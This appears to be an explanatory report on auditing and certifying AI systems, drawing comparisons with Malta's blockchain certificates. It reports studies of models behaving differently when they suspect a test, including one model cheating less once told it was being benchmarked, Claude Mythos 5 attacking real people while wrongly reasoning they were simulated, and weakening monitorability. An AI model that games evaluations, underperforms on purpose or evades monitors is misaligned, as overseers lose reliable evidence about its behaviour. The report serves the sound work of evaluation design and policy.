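Malta's certificates probably failed mainly because developers could do the same business without them. The White House accord is also voluntary, yet six large companies signed it. They may have more to gain than Malta's developers did, since the government that wants the audits could also regulate the companies. Voluntary promises are easy to weaken, though. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who then does very little.

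*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would replace such promises with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
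| Control over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The government can block dangerous models |
| Other main difference | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties | It amounts to a licensing system | It sets no binding federal safety standards |

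The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing, somewhat as South Korea's security agency certified exchanges, while the other two bills would rely on outside organisations, as Malta did. Government evaluators would not depend for work on the companies they test, but the government would have to hire scarce experts whom those companies can pay more. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the accuracy of outside organisations' reports would depend a lot on who chose and paid them.

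Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside frontier companies and letting the government block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act addresses the same concern more broadly by letting the regulator require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

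David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). No regulator exists yet to be captured, but large companies can also benefit from helping to write the rules, especially if compliance costs them little and keeps smaller rivals out. Malta's proposed rules for enhanced audits would have shut out small audit firms in this way.

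Whether the objection is fair depends on details such as which companies the law would cover and who would set the standards. The waiting period weakens the objection, since a delay of two or three months would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. An earlier draft bill, which Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and which was leaked, gives critics better grounds for suspicion. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The draft leaked in October, before Amodei's new proposals, so it may no longer represent what Anthropic wants.

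Even a strong law can take effect late. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Malta's compulsory audits also started late, but the exchanges' software may have changed little in the meantime. METR, by contrast, expected its findings about AI agents to become outdated within months.

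## What breaks when a system's code does not explain its behaviour?

A careful reader of a small smart contract can sometimes establish what it will do in every possible case. An auditor can learn very little about an AI model's behaviour from its code, because the behaviour depends on numbers learnt in training. The auditor has to test the model on a sample of cases instead and estimate how often it fails.

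### Proving a rule

Suppose the auditor of the camera company's payment contract wants to establish that the contract never pays out more on a sale than the buyer deposited. Money can leave only as a payment to the seller, a refund to the buyer or a transfer by the administrator. The auditor reads the code for all three and finds that each sets the sale's balance to zero before sending the money, and sends nothing if the balance is already zero. So only the first one to run can pay anything.

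This reasoning covers every sale in any order, including combinations nobody has thought of. The savings contract that paid a thief twice would fail the same check, because it sent the money before reducing the balance. There are many more cases to check when contracts depend on other contracts, though formal verification lets a computer do much of the checking.

Now suppose the company adds an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The program that runs it may be short. It turns the customer's words into numbers, combines them with billions of learned numbers called weights, and turns the result back into words. An auditor could confirm that every line is correct and still not know whether the assistant explains the refund rules properly. Nobody can work out a trained model's behaviour by reading its code or weights, a problem known as opacity.

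Trying every input is also impossible. The number of possible 100-word messages using a 10,000-word vocabulary is a 1 followed by 400 zeros. Ellul and colleagues accepted in 2021 that analysing a learning system's code might show that its programmers had implemented it correctly, but that using the code to work out the system's behaviour was probably intractable.

The contract's rule can also be written as one line of mathematics. "Never mislead a customer" has no equally exact mathematical version, so an auditor would have nothing precise to prove, even with unlimited computing power.

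Some models are much less opaque than others. If the lender scored its applicants by adding up ten weighted answers, an auditor could read off how much each answer counted.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor puts 3,000 questions to the assistant and finds no serious mistakes. If the assistant failed once in every 1,000 questions, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each one, but only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

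A shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests run without a failure. The table applies this to an assistant that handles a million questions a day.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. But a customer who hears that an assistant passed 3,000 tests in a row may not realise that it could still fail 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable for wrong opening hours but not for wrong drug doses. Getting the limit down to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every answer. If another AI model did the judging, its mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

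The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, she might learn little more than she would from 30 tests. After 30 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 1 in 10.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 test questions are in English, but 2 per cent of customers write in Maltese and the assistant misleads one in ten of them. Out of a million questions a day, 20,000 are in Maltese, and 2,000 of those get a misleading answer. That is twice the limit the auditor calculated, even though her arithmetic was correct.

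She could fix this by drawing her questions at random from real customers' messages. But that works only if the assistant treats an auditor's question the same way as a customer's.

### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may pick up clues that it is being tested. For example, the situation may be tidier than real work or contain a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. If the model then acts differently, the auditor's results may be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

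AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives examples. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

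A very cautious auditor might count only the runs in which the model never raised the possibility that it was being tested. At that rate, 3,000 tests would shrink to 120, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 40. This is probably too pessimistic, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as usual. But it can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so even the 120 may not be reliable.

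There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison used a single scenario and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an auditor who ran the task only with the extra line would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without it.

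Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar real work. The tasks were long, and during each one the model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do.

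Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a test for a hacking contest might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work. This could also explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

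Auditors can't make the same adjustment for every model that detects it is being tested. One model may suppress a fault because it has correctly inferred what the auditor is looking for, while another may show a fault it wouldn't have in real use because it has inferred wrongly.

The accident in AISI's hacking test, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, is a good reason not to ignore bad behaviour even if a model believed that everything around it was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat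 such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Clean test results need to be interpreted with more caution. AISI called it encouraging that two earlier Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests. But it added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested had affected the results. An auditor's certificate for an AI model would need a similar warning, which would make the certificate less attractive to buy.

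Evaluators are trying to make their tests harder for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models can tell a particular set of tests from real use, so an auditor could drop the most obvious ones. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and after release, simulations of real use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

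Monitoring real use avoids some of the problem because the cases are genuine. A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties this method depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

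### Queries, internals and records

An auditor can also ask for more than the model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three sources of information: queries, the model's internals, and company records of how the model was built and used. The lender's biased model, which had learnt to mark applicants down for gaps in employment, shows how these sources differ.

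| Access | What an auditor might find | What she might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Adding a nine-month employment gap to an application lowers its score from 64 to 52. | The whole problem, if she doesn't think to vary employment |
| Internals | The model gives employment gaps a lot of weight. | Where the model learnt this |
| Company records | In March, staff began recording payment breaks for maternity leave as missed payments. | Anything the lender didn't record or didn't hand over |

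Access to internals also lets an auditor retrain a copy of the model. If a little extra training on a task makes the model good at it, the model may already have had the ability, and an auditor using only ordinary queries would have missed it.

For the lender, the records are the most useful source because they show the cause, but the auditor might not know what to look for in them until her queries showed that something was wrong.

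*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that auditors should at minimum be able to query a system, because queries provide evidence about the actual system and their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. That was a reasonable view of a simple scoring model, but it is hard to maintain for a model that may recognise an auditor's questions, since the answers show only how the model responds to questions like those.

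*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use only what ordinary customers could, and very few had access to internals. At the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance, an auditor spends a few weeks or months querying several versions of a model and reading a limited set of documents. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps in the company's safety policies, but not abilities that take skill to draw out or anything the company deliberately hides.

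Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that such an audit costs between 300,000 and 600,000 dollars. The next level, which involves months of work, fuller records and staff interviews, might cost a million dollars or more. At that level, an auditor could catch a company reporting only its most favourable test results. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even with an auditor's fee added, Malta's 45,000-euro certificate looks cheap in comparison.

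Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access so that they can understand its systems as well as the company does. This helps if the company knows about a problem and hasn't disclosed it, but even complete access helps less if the company doesn't understand the model either. The same limit applies to a reviewer who sees only the company's own risk report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, because the report can't cover problems the company has missed.

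METR faced this difficulty in its November study of Anthropic. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted was ambiguous even to people who had seen it, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might make models less opaque. Its simplest tool is a probe, a small formula for detecting a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers record that activity while the model processes two groups of prompts, then train the probe to tell the groups apart.

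In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes on six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each type, the best probe for each model would rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that all six models internally represent the two types of prompt differently, whether or not they write about the difference. But the weakest of these probes would make too many mistakes to show whether a model had recognised a particular test.

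A probe might also just pick up differences in wording. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that the internal signals survived when the researchers reworded the prompts. They could also strengthen or weaken the signals by altering a model's activity as it ran. An auditor with access to internals could use this method to suppress a model's test awareness and see whether it behaved worse, which she couldn't do with queries. She would still have to interpret the result cautiously, because the study also found that test awareness has several aspects, and suppressing one might leave others.

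Anthropic already uses interpretability tools in its audits. For each test transcript, an investigator uses them to examine the model's internal activity, and a second model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tested model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

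These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post that criticises the company for giving little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism seems fair, because someone deciding whether to trust the audit needs to know whether the 43 per cent of transcripts made the model look safer than it is, and the percentage alone can't show that.

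In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) gave a cautious view of the field, based on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. Companies were starting to use simple probes in their products. Auditors were experimenting with more advanced methods, but these were not mature enough for wide use where safety depended on them.

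For now, interpretability is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a probe suggests that a model recognised a test, the auditor knows to redesign the test. If the probe finds nothing, the model may still have recognised the test but represented this in a way the probe doesn't detect.

### Certifying the process instead

Supporters of certification could reply that blockchain systems weren't fully predictable either. The camera company's lending contract followed its code exactly and still lost money when a dealer manipulated the price it relied on. Maltese auditors examined the company's staff and procedures as well as the code, and the MDIA's AI audits also covered design and development. According to Ellul and colleagues, auditors had to check that the developers had designed the system to assist people without overriding them, followed the law and identified the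 risks.

The comparison has some force, but an auditor could work out what the lending contract would do at any given price, so she was unsure only about how the price might change. With a trained model, she is also unsure how the system itself will respond.

An audit of the process can still establish useful facts, such as whether the company tests its model before release, who can stop a launch and whether anyone reads complaints. Careful companies probably find more faults. But drawing a conclusion about a particular model from these facts is much harder.

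Suppose two companies follow the same certified procedure. Each puts 3,000 questions to its assistant, has a committee review the answers, and launches only if the committee finds no serious mistakes. One company takes its questions from real customers' messages. The other invents tidy questions that the model easily recognises as a test. Both earn the certificate, but only the first has good evidence that its assistant is reliable. To tell them apart, the certifier would have to judge the questions as well as the procedure, and would then face all the problems of sampling.

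Brundage and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which an audit correctly assesses one process but gives a false picture of the company's overall risk. For example, a company might control its public assistant well while its staff use an internal version with far broader permissions. An auditor who saw only the public version could write an accurate report that still misled readers about the risk from the company as a whole.

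The studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, linked good procedures to better results because researchers could measure the results separately. A similar study of AI companies would need to count failures found outside the companies' own tests, such as accidents and complaints in real use.

Safeguards are a better subject for certification because many are ordinary software. If the camera company let its assistant issue refunds, it could pass each one through a small separate program that rejects any amount above what the buyer paid. An auditor could prove that rule as she did for the payment contract, and it would hold whatever the model had learnt. Malta's harness applied the same idea to a model's inputs and outputs.

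But this works only for harm that a program can detect. If the assistant wrongly tells a buyer that she has missed the refund deadline, she may give up her claim to 400 euros. No money moves, so the refund program has nothing to reject.

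## What breaks when the system keeps changing?

A certificate describes a system at one point in time, so it is useful only while the system stays roughly as the auditor found it. The small program that checks refunds could keep its certificate for years because its rule won't change, but the assistant behind it may be running on a different model by spring.

### Fixed code and upgradeable contracts

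On Ethereum, a developer generally can't edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. This makes the code hard to repair but well suited to certification. If an auditor had approved the camera company's payment contract in 2019, the MDIA could have confirmed in 2026 that the code still matched the hash in the audit file. The auditor's conclusions about the code would still be true, even if the courier had new software by then.

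Developers found a way around this with upgradeable contracts, which divide the work between two contracts. Customers deal with the first, which holds the money and passes each request to the second, which contains the rules. The first also stores the address of the second. Anyone with the upgrade key can replace that address with the address of a new contract, and the new rules then apply to money customers have already deposited. Customers keep using the first contract's address and may not notice the change.

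The camera company could use an upgrade to fix its fourteen-day refund clock, but a thief with the key could use one to send every deposit to himself. Even an honest upgrade can introduce a fault. In August 2022 Nomad, a service for moving crypto assets between blockchains, lost about 190 million dollars after a routine upgrade made its contract accept withdrawal requests that nobody had verified. An audit of the earlier version could not have found this fault because the upgrade introduced it.

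Under Malta's draft rules, an upgrade was a material change, so either an auditor had to confirm that the last opinion still stood or the Malta Digital Innovation Authority had to approve the upgrade. Anything that altered users' rights or the technical administrator's powers also counted as a material change. The rule would therefore have applied if a company shortened its refund period by changing a setting, even though the code stayed the same. Yearly audits and the two-year certification term limited how long an unreported change could go unnoticed.

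This was workable for contracts because an auditor can compare two versions. If an upgrade changes 12 lines out of 900, she can read those lines and work out which of her earlier conclusions depend on them. With a retrained model, she might find that billions of weights have shifted slightly, but she couldn't tell from that whether the assistant still explains refunds correctly. To confirm her old opinion, she would have to repeat many of her tests, which could cost almost as much as a new audit.

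### Four kinds of change

A capability change is a change in what an AI system can do, whether from a new model, new tools or better ways of using the existing model. A system can also become more dangerous without a capability change when the world around it changes. The table applies Malta's draft rule to the camera company's assistant, which runs on a model rented from an AI developer.

| What changes | Example | Would the rule apply? |
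|---|---|---|
| The model | The company switches to the developer's next model. | Yes, if the certificate covers the model. Perhaps not, if the blueprint treats it as an outside service. |
| The version of the same model | The developer retrains the model but keeps its name. | In principle, on the same condition, but the company may not know about the update. |
| The tools or instructions around it | The company connects the assistant to its refund system, rewrites its instructions or gives it more computing time. | Yes for the connection, if it alters audited software. Unclear for the instructions, and probably not for the computing time. |
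| The world | The courier starts printing order numbers on parcels. | No, because the company has changed nothing. |

In the last example, the assistant tells anyone who gives an order number what the parcel contains. This was harmless while only the buyer and seller knew the number. Now a thief who sees the label can find out which parcels contain expensive cameras.

Recent tests of hacking ability show how much the first three kinds of change can matter. On the effect of a new model, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on several sets of tasks. In one set, which involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent. On the hard ones, the rate rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

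Updates to the same model can also change what it can do. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer version also completed an industrial range that no earlier model had completed, which makes a real improvement more likely. A certificate that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions.

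A model can do more even if its weights don't change. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model's results kept improving as the testers let it process more tokens (short pieces of text), up to their limit of 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A company can raise such a limit by changing one number in its settings, and an auditor might not think to ask about it.

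The world around a system can also change within months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Open-weight models are much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. A payment system that was safe from ordinary thieves in January might face much more capable ones by August. AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

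### Eight models under one certificate

Suppose the developer releases a new model every three months and the camera company always switches immediately. A two-year certificate would span eight models, but the auditor would have examined only the first.

The company could instead pay for a new audit of each model. If an audit takes two months and starts on the day of release, the assistant has no valid certificate for those two months. It is then certified for one month before the next model replaces it. Over two years, customers would have a certified assistant for eight of the 24 months.

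The share of time covered is the interval between models minus the length of the audit, divided by the interval. With a new model every three months, it works out as follows:

| Length of each audit | Share of time with a valid certificate |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 85% |
| One month | 67% |
| Two months | 33% |
| Three months | 0% |

An auditor who used all of the three months that Malta's draft rules allowed would finish on the day the next model came out.

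The company could avoid these gaps by keeping the old model until the new one passes. Its assistant would then always be certified, but customers would get each model two months late. If the developer had the model audited before release, everyone would have to wait. The delay would give uncertified rivals an advantage, and it could be harmful if the new model fixed a serious fault in the old one. Developers may also keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an auditor who starts early might examine a version that no customer will use.

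Repeated audits are expensive too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest audit of a frontier model would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so eight would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million. Later audits might be cheaper, because the auditor would already know the company and could reuse some tests.

A new model every three months is a realistic pace. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, then GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates AISI's tests of the newest model to 10–13 November, shortly before its launch. The tests took only four days and covered one kind of ability, yet AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. Amodei's proposed waiting period would allow time for a longer examination.

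### How fast hacking ability grew in 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI warned at the time that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish the best models, and it began building harder ones.

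The hardest simulation, Zero Energy, models the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It is the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built the simulation with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Better secured, following many standard defensive practices |
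| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Security staff responding to attacks | No | No |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Successful runs took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of 429 dollars. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the medians were 15.4 hours and 168 dollars. Both models formed and tested their own ideas about how to get in, and built tools to help them. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before.

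Several test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching, so the test didn't show whether the models could avoid detection. A mistake in AISI's setup of the range also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

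The comparison with April is rough because the two ranges are different and AISI could not say precisely how much harder the second one is. The comparison among OpenAI's models is better evidence because all three attempted the same range. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, but by mid-November its successor's successor completed the range every time. AISI noted that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect how AISI ran the test. But Irregular, using different tasks, also found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

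AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long human experts take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a two-year certificate, the length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Nobody can safely project either rate two years ahead, but a regulator that had used the first estimate to choose a certificate's length would have had to reconsider it three months later.

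### When the criteria become outdated

Tests can become outdated as quickly as the models they measure. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model that could complete the range, the rule would have distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors but not the two Astra models from each other, although one is much faster and cheaper. AISI plans a new version of the range that will test breaking in from outside and moving around inside separately.

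Laws usually take longer to change than tests. The MDIA complained in its report for 2022 that the technology often changed before the legislative process was finished, so amendments quickly became redundant. It was working on legislation to let it act faster. The EU has had similar trouble. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start to apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

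Malta gave companies at least six months before new guidelines applied, which was fair to those that had designed their systems around the old ones. But if a new model comes out every three months, at least two could come out before a certificate holder had to meet the new guidelines.

To keep criteria current, Cihon and colleagues suggest that an expert body meet regularly to revise them, with a budget for research, and that a sunset clause end the programme unless someone updates it. They also recommend criteria that stay relevant as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers. But such criteria last partly because they are not about any particular model, so a team that has had the training can still release a model that misleads its customers.

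However, quick revision makes it harder for companies to plan. It also lets a regulator not only tighten a rule quickly but drop it, as the MFSA did with the blockchain systems audit.

### Reassessing after a substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the developer's legal duties. This rule matters a lot because certificates from notified bodies can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. A developer that released a model every three months would release 16 or 20 models in that time.

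This saves the lender from a new assessment every time it corrects a spelling mistake. It would probably need one if it replaced its scoring formula with a large language model. If a notified body had to do the assessment, the lender would also have to pay a fee and wait.

The rule's weak point is that the developer is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't. Even an honest developer may not know. The lender has to test a retrained model to find out whether it is still accurate and fair enough, and that testing is a large part of the assessment it was hoping to avoid. The rule also doesn't apply when the world changes but nobody has modified the system.

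### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explicit authority to approve changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

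Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It might plan to retrain the software every six months on scans from more hospitals, and release a new version only if it still found at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a separate set of test scans without raising more false alarms. Patients would get improvements sooner, and the FDA would have set the conditions before the company had a new version to sell. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the developer specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

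Most of the cost comes at the start, when the company writes a detailed plan and the regulator reviews it. Good test scans are also expensive, and the company needs fresh ones from time to time. If it keeps using the same scans to choose new versions, the software may end up doing well on those scans and worse on others.

This approach works for a narrow system whose improvements the manufacturer can foresee. The lender could use it for monthly retraining, with a fixed limit on the gap between approval rates for men and women. It is much less suitable for replacing one general-purpose model with another, because the developer may discover some of the new model's abilities only after training it, too late to describe them in the plan the regulator approves.

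### Letting ability decide when a certificate expires

A certificate could also expire when a system reaches a specified level of ability, whatever the date. AI companies already use such thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

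OpenAI tested its safeguards more when it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It later concluded that both GPT-6.2 models had reached it, and AISI said its results supported the rating for Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The precautions therefore changed with the model's measured ability. But OpenAI set the threshold and decided what reaching it should require, whereas under a certification scheme an outside body would do both.

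This remedy could deal with a new model, an update or new tools if someone repeated the tests after each change. It could also deal with some changes in the world around the system. For example, a payment system's certificate could expire once any open-weight model can complete a range like Zero Energy.

Running the tests can be cheap, with twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost coming to about $2,000. Building them is more expensive, because a range that took five months of expert work may be useful for only one generation of models.

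The weak point is that a model can fail a test of an ability it has. The testers may have given it too little time or poor instructions, or the model may have underperformed because it detected signs of a test. The certificate would then remain valid for too long. A system can also go wrong without gaining a new ability or crossing any threshold, as when an assistant starts giving customers the wrong refund deadline.

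### Monitoring continuously

Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, which keeps the information behind a certificate up to date. Malta's harness and forensic node could have supported such assessment. The EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems after release, but their developers do it themselves.

Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen conversations with the assistant every day. On Monday the developer updates the model, and it starts misleading one customer in 100. Monday's sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of these mistakes. This method works even when nobody tells the auditor about the update. It can also detect some changes in the world, such as a sudden increase in people asking what is inside a parcel.

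Someone has to read more than 100,000 conversations every year, indefinitely, and customers may not want a stranger to read theirs. A certificate that the auditor can suspend on any day is also less convenient, because a customer who saw it in March would have to look it up again in April.

Monitoring also finds problems only after they have started. If the assistant answers a million questions a day, it will have misled about 10,000 customers by Monday evening. The company can correct wrong answers about refunds and compensate the people affected, but some other harms are much harder to undo. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an auditor who checked once a day might learn of a similar attack only after it was over.
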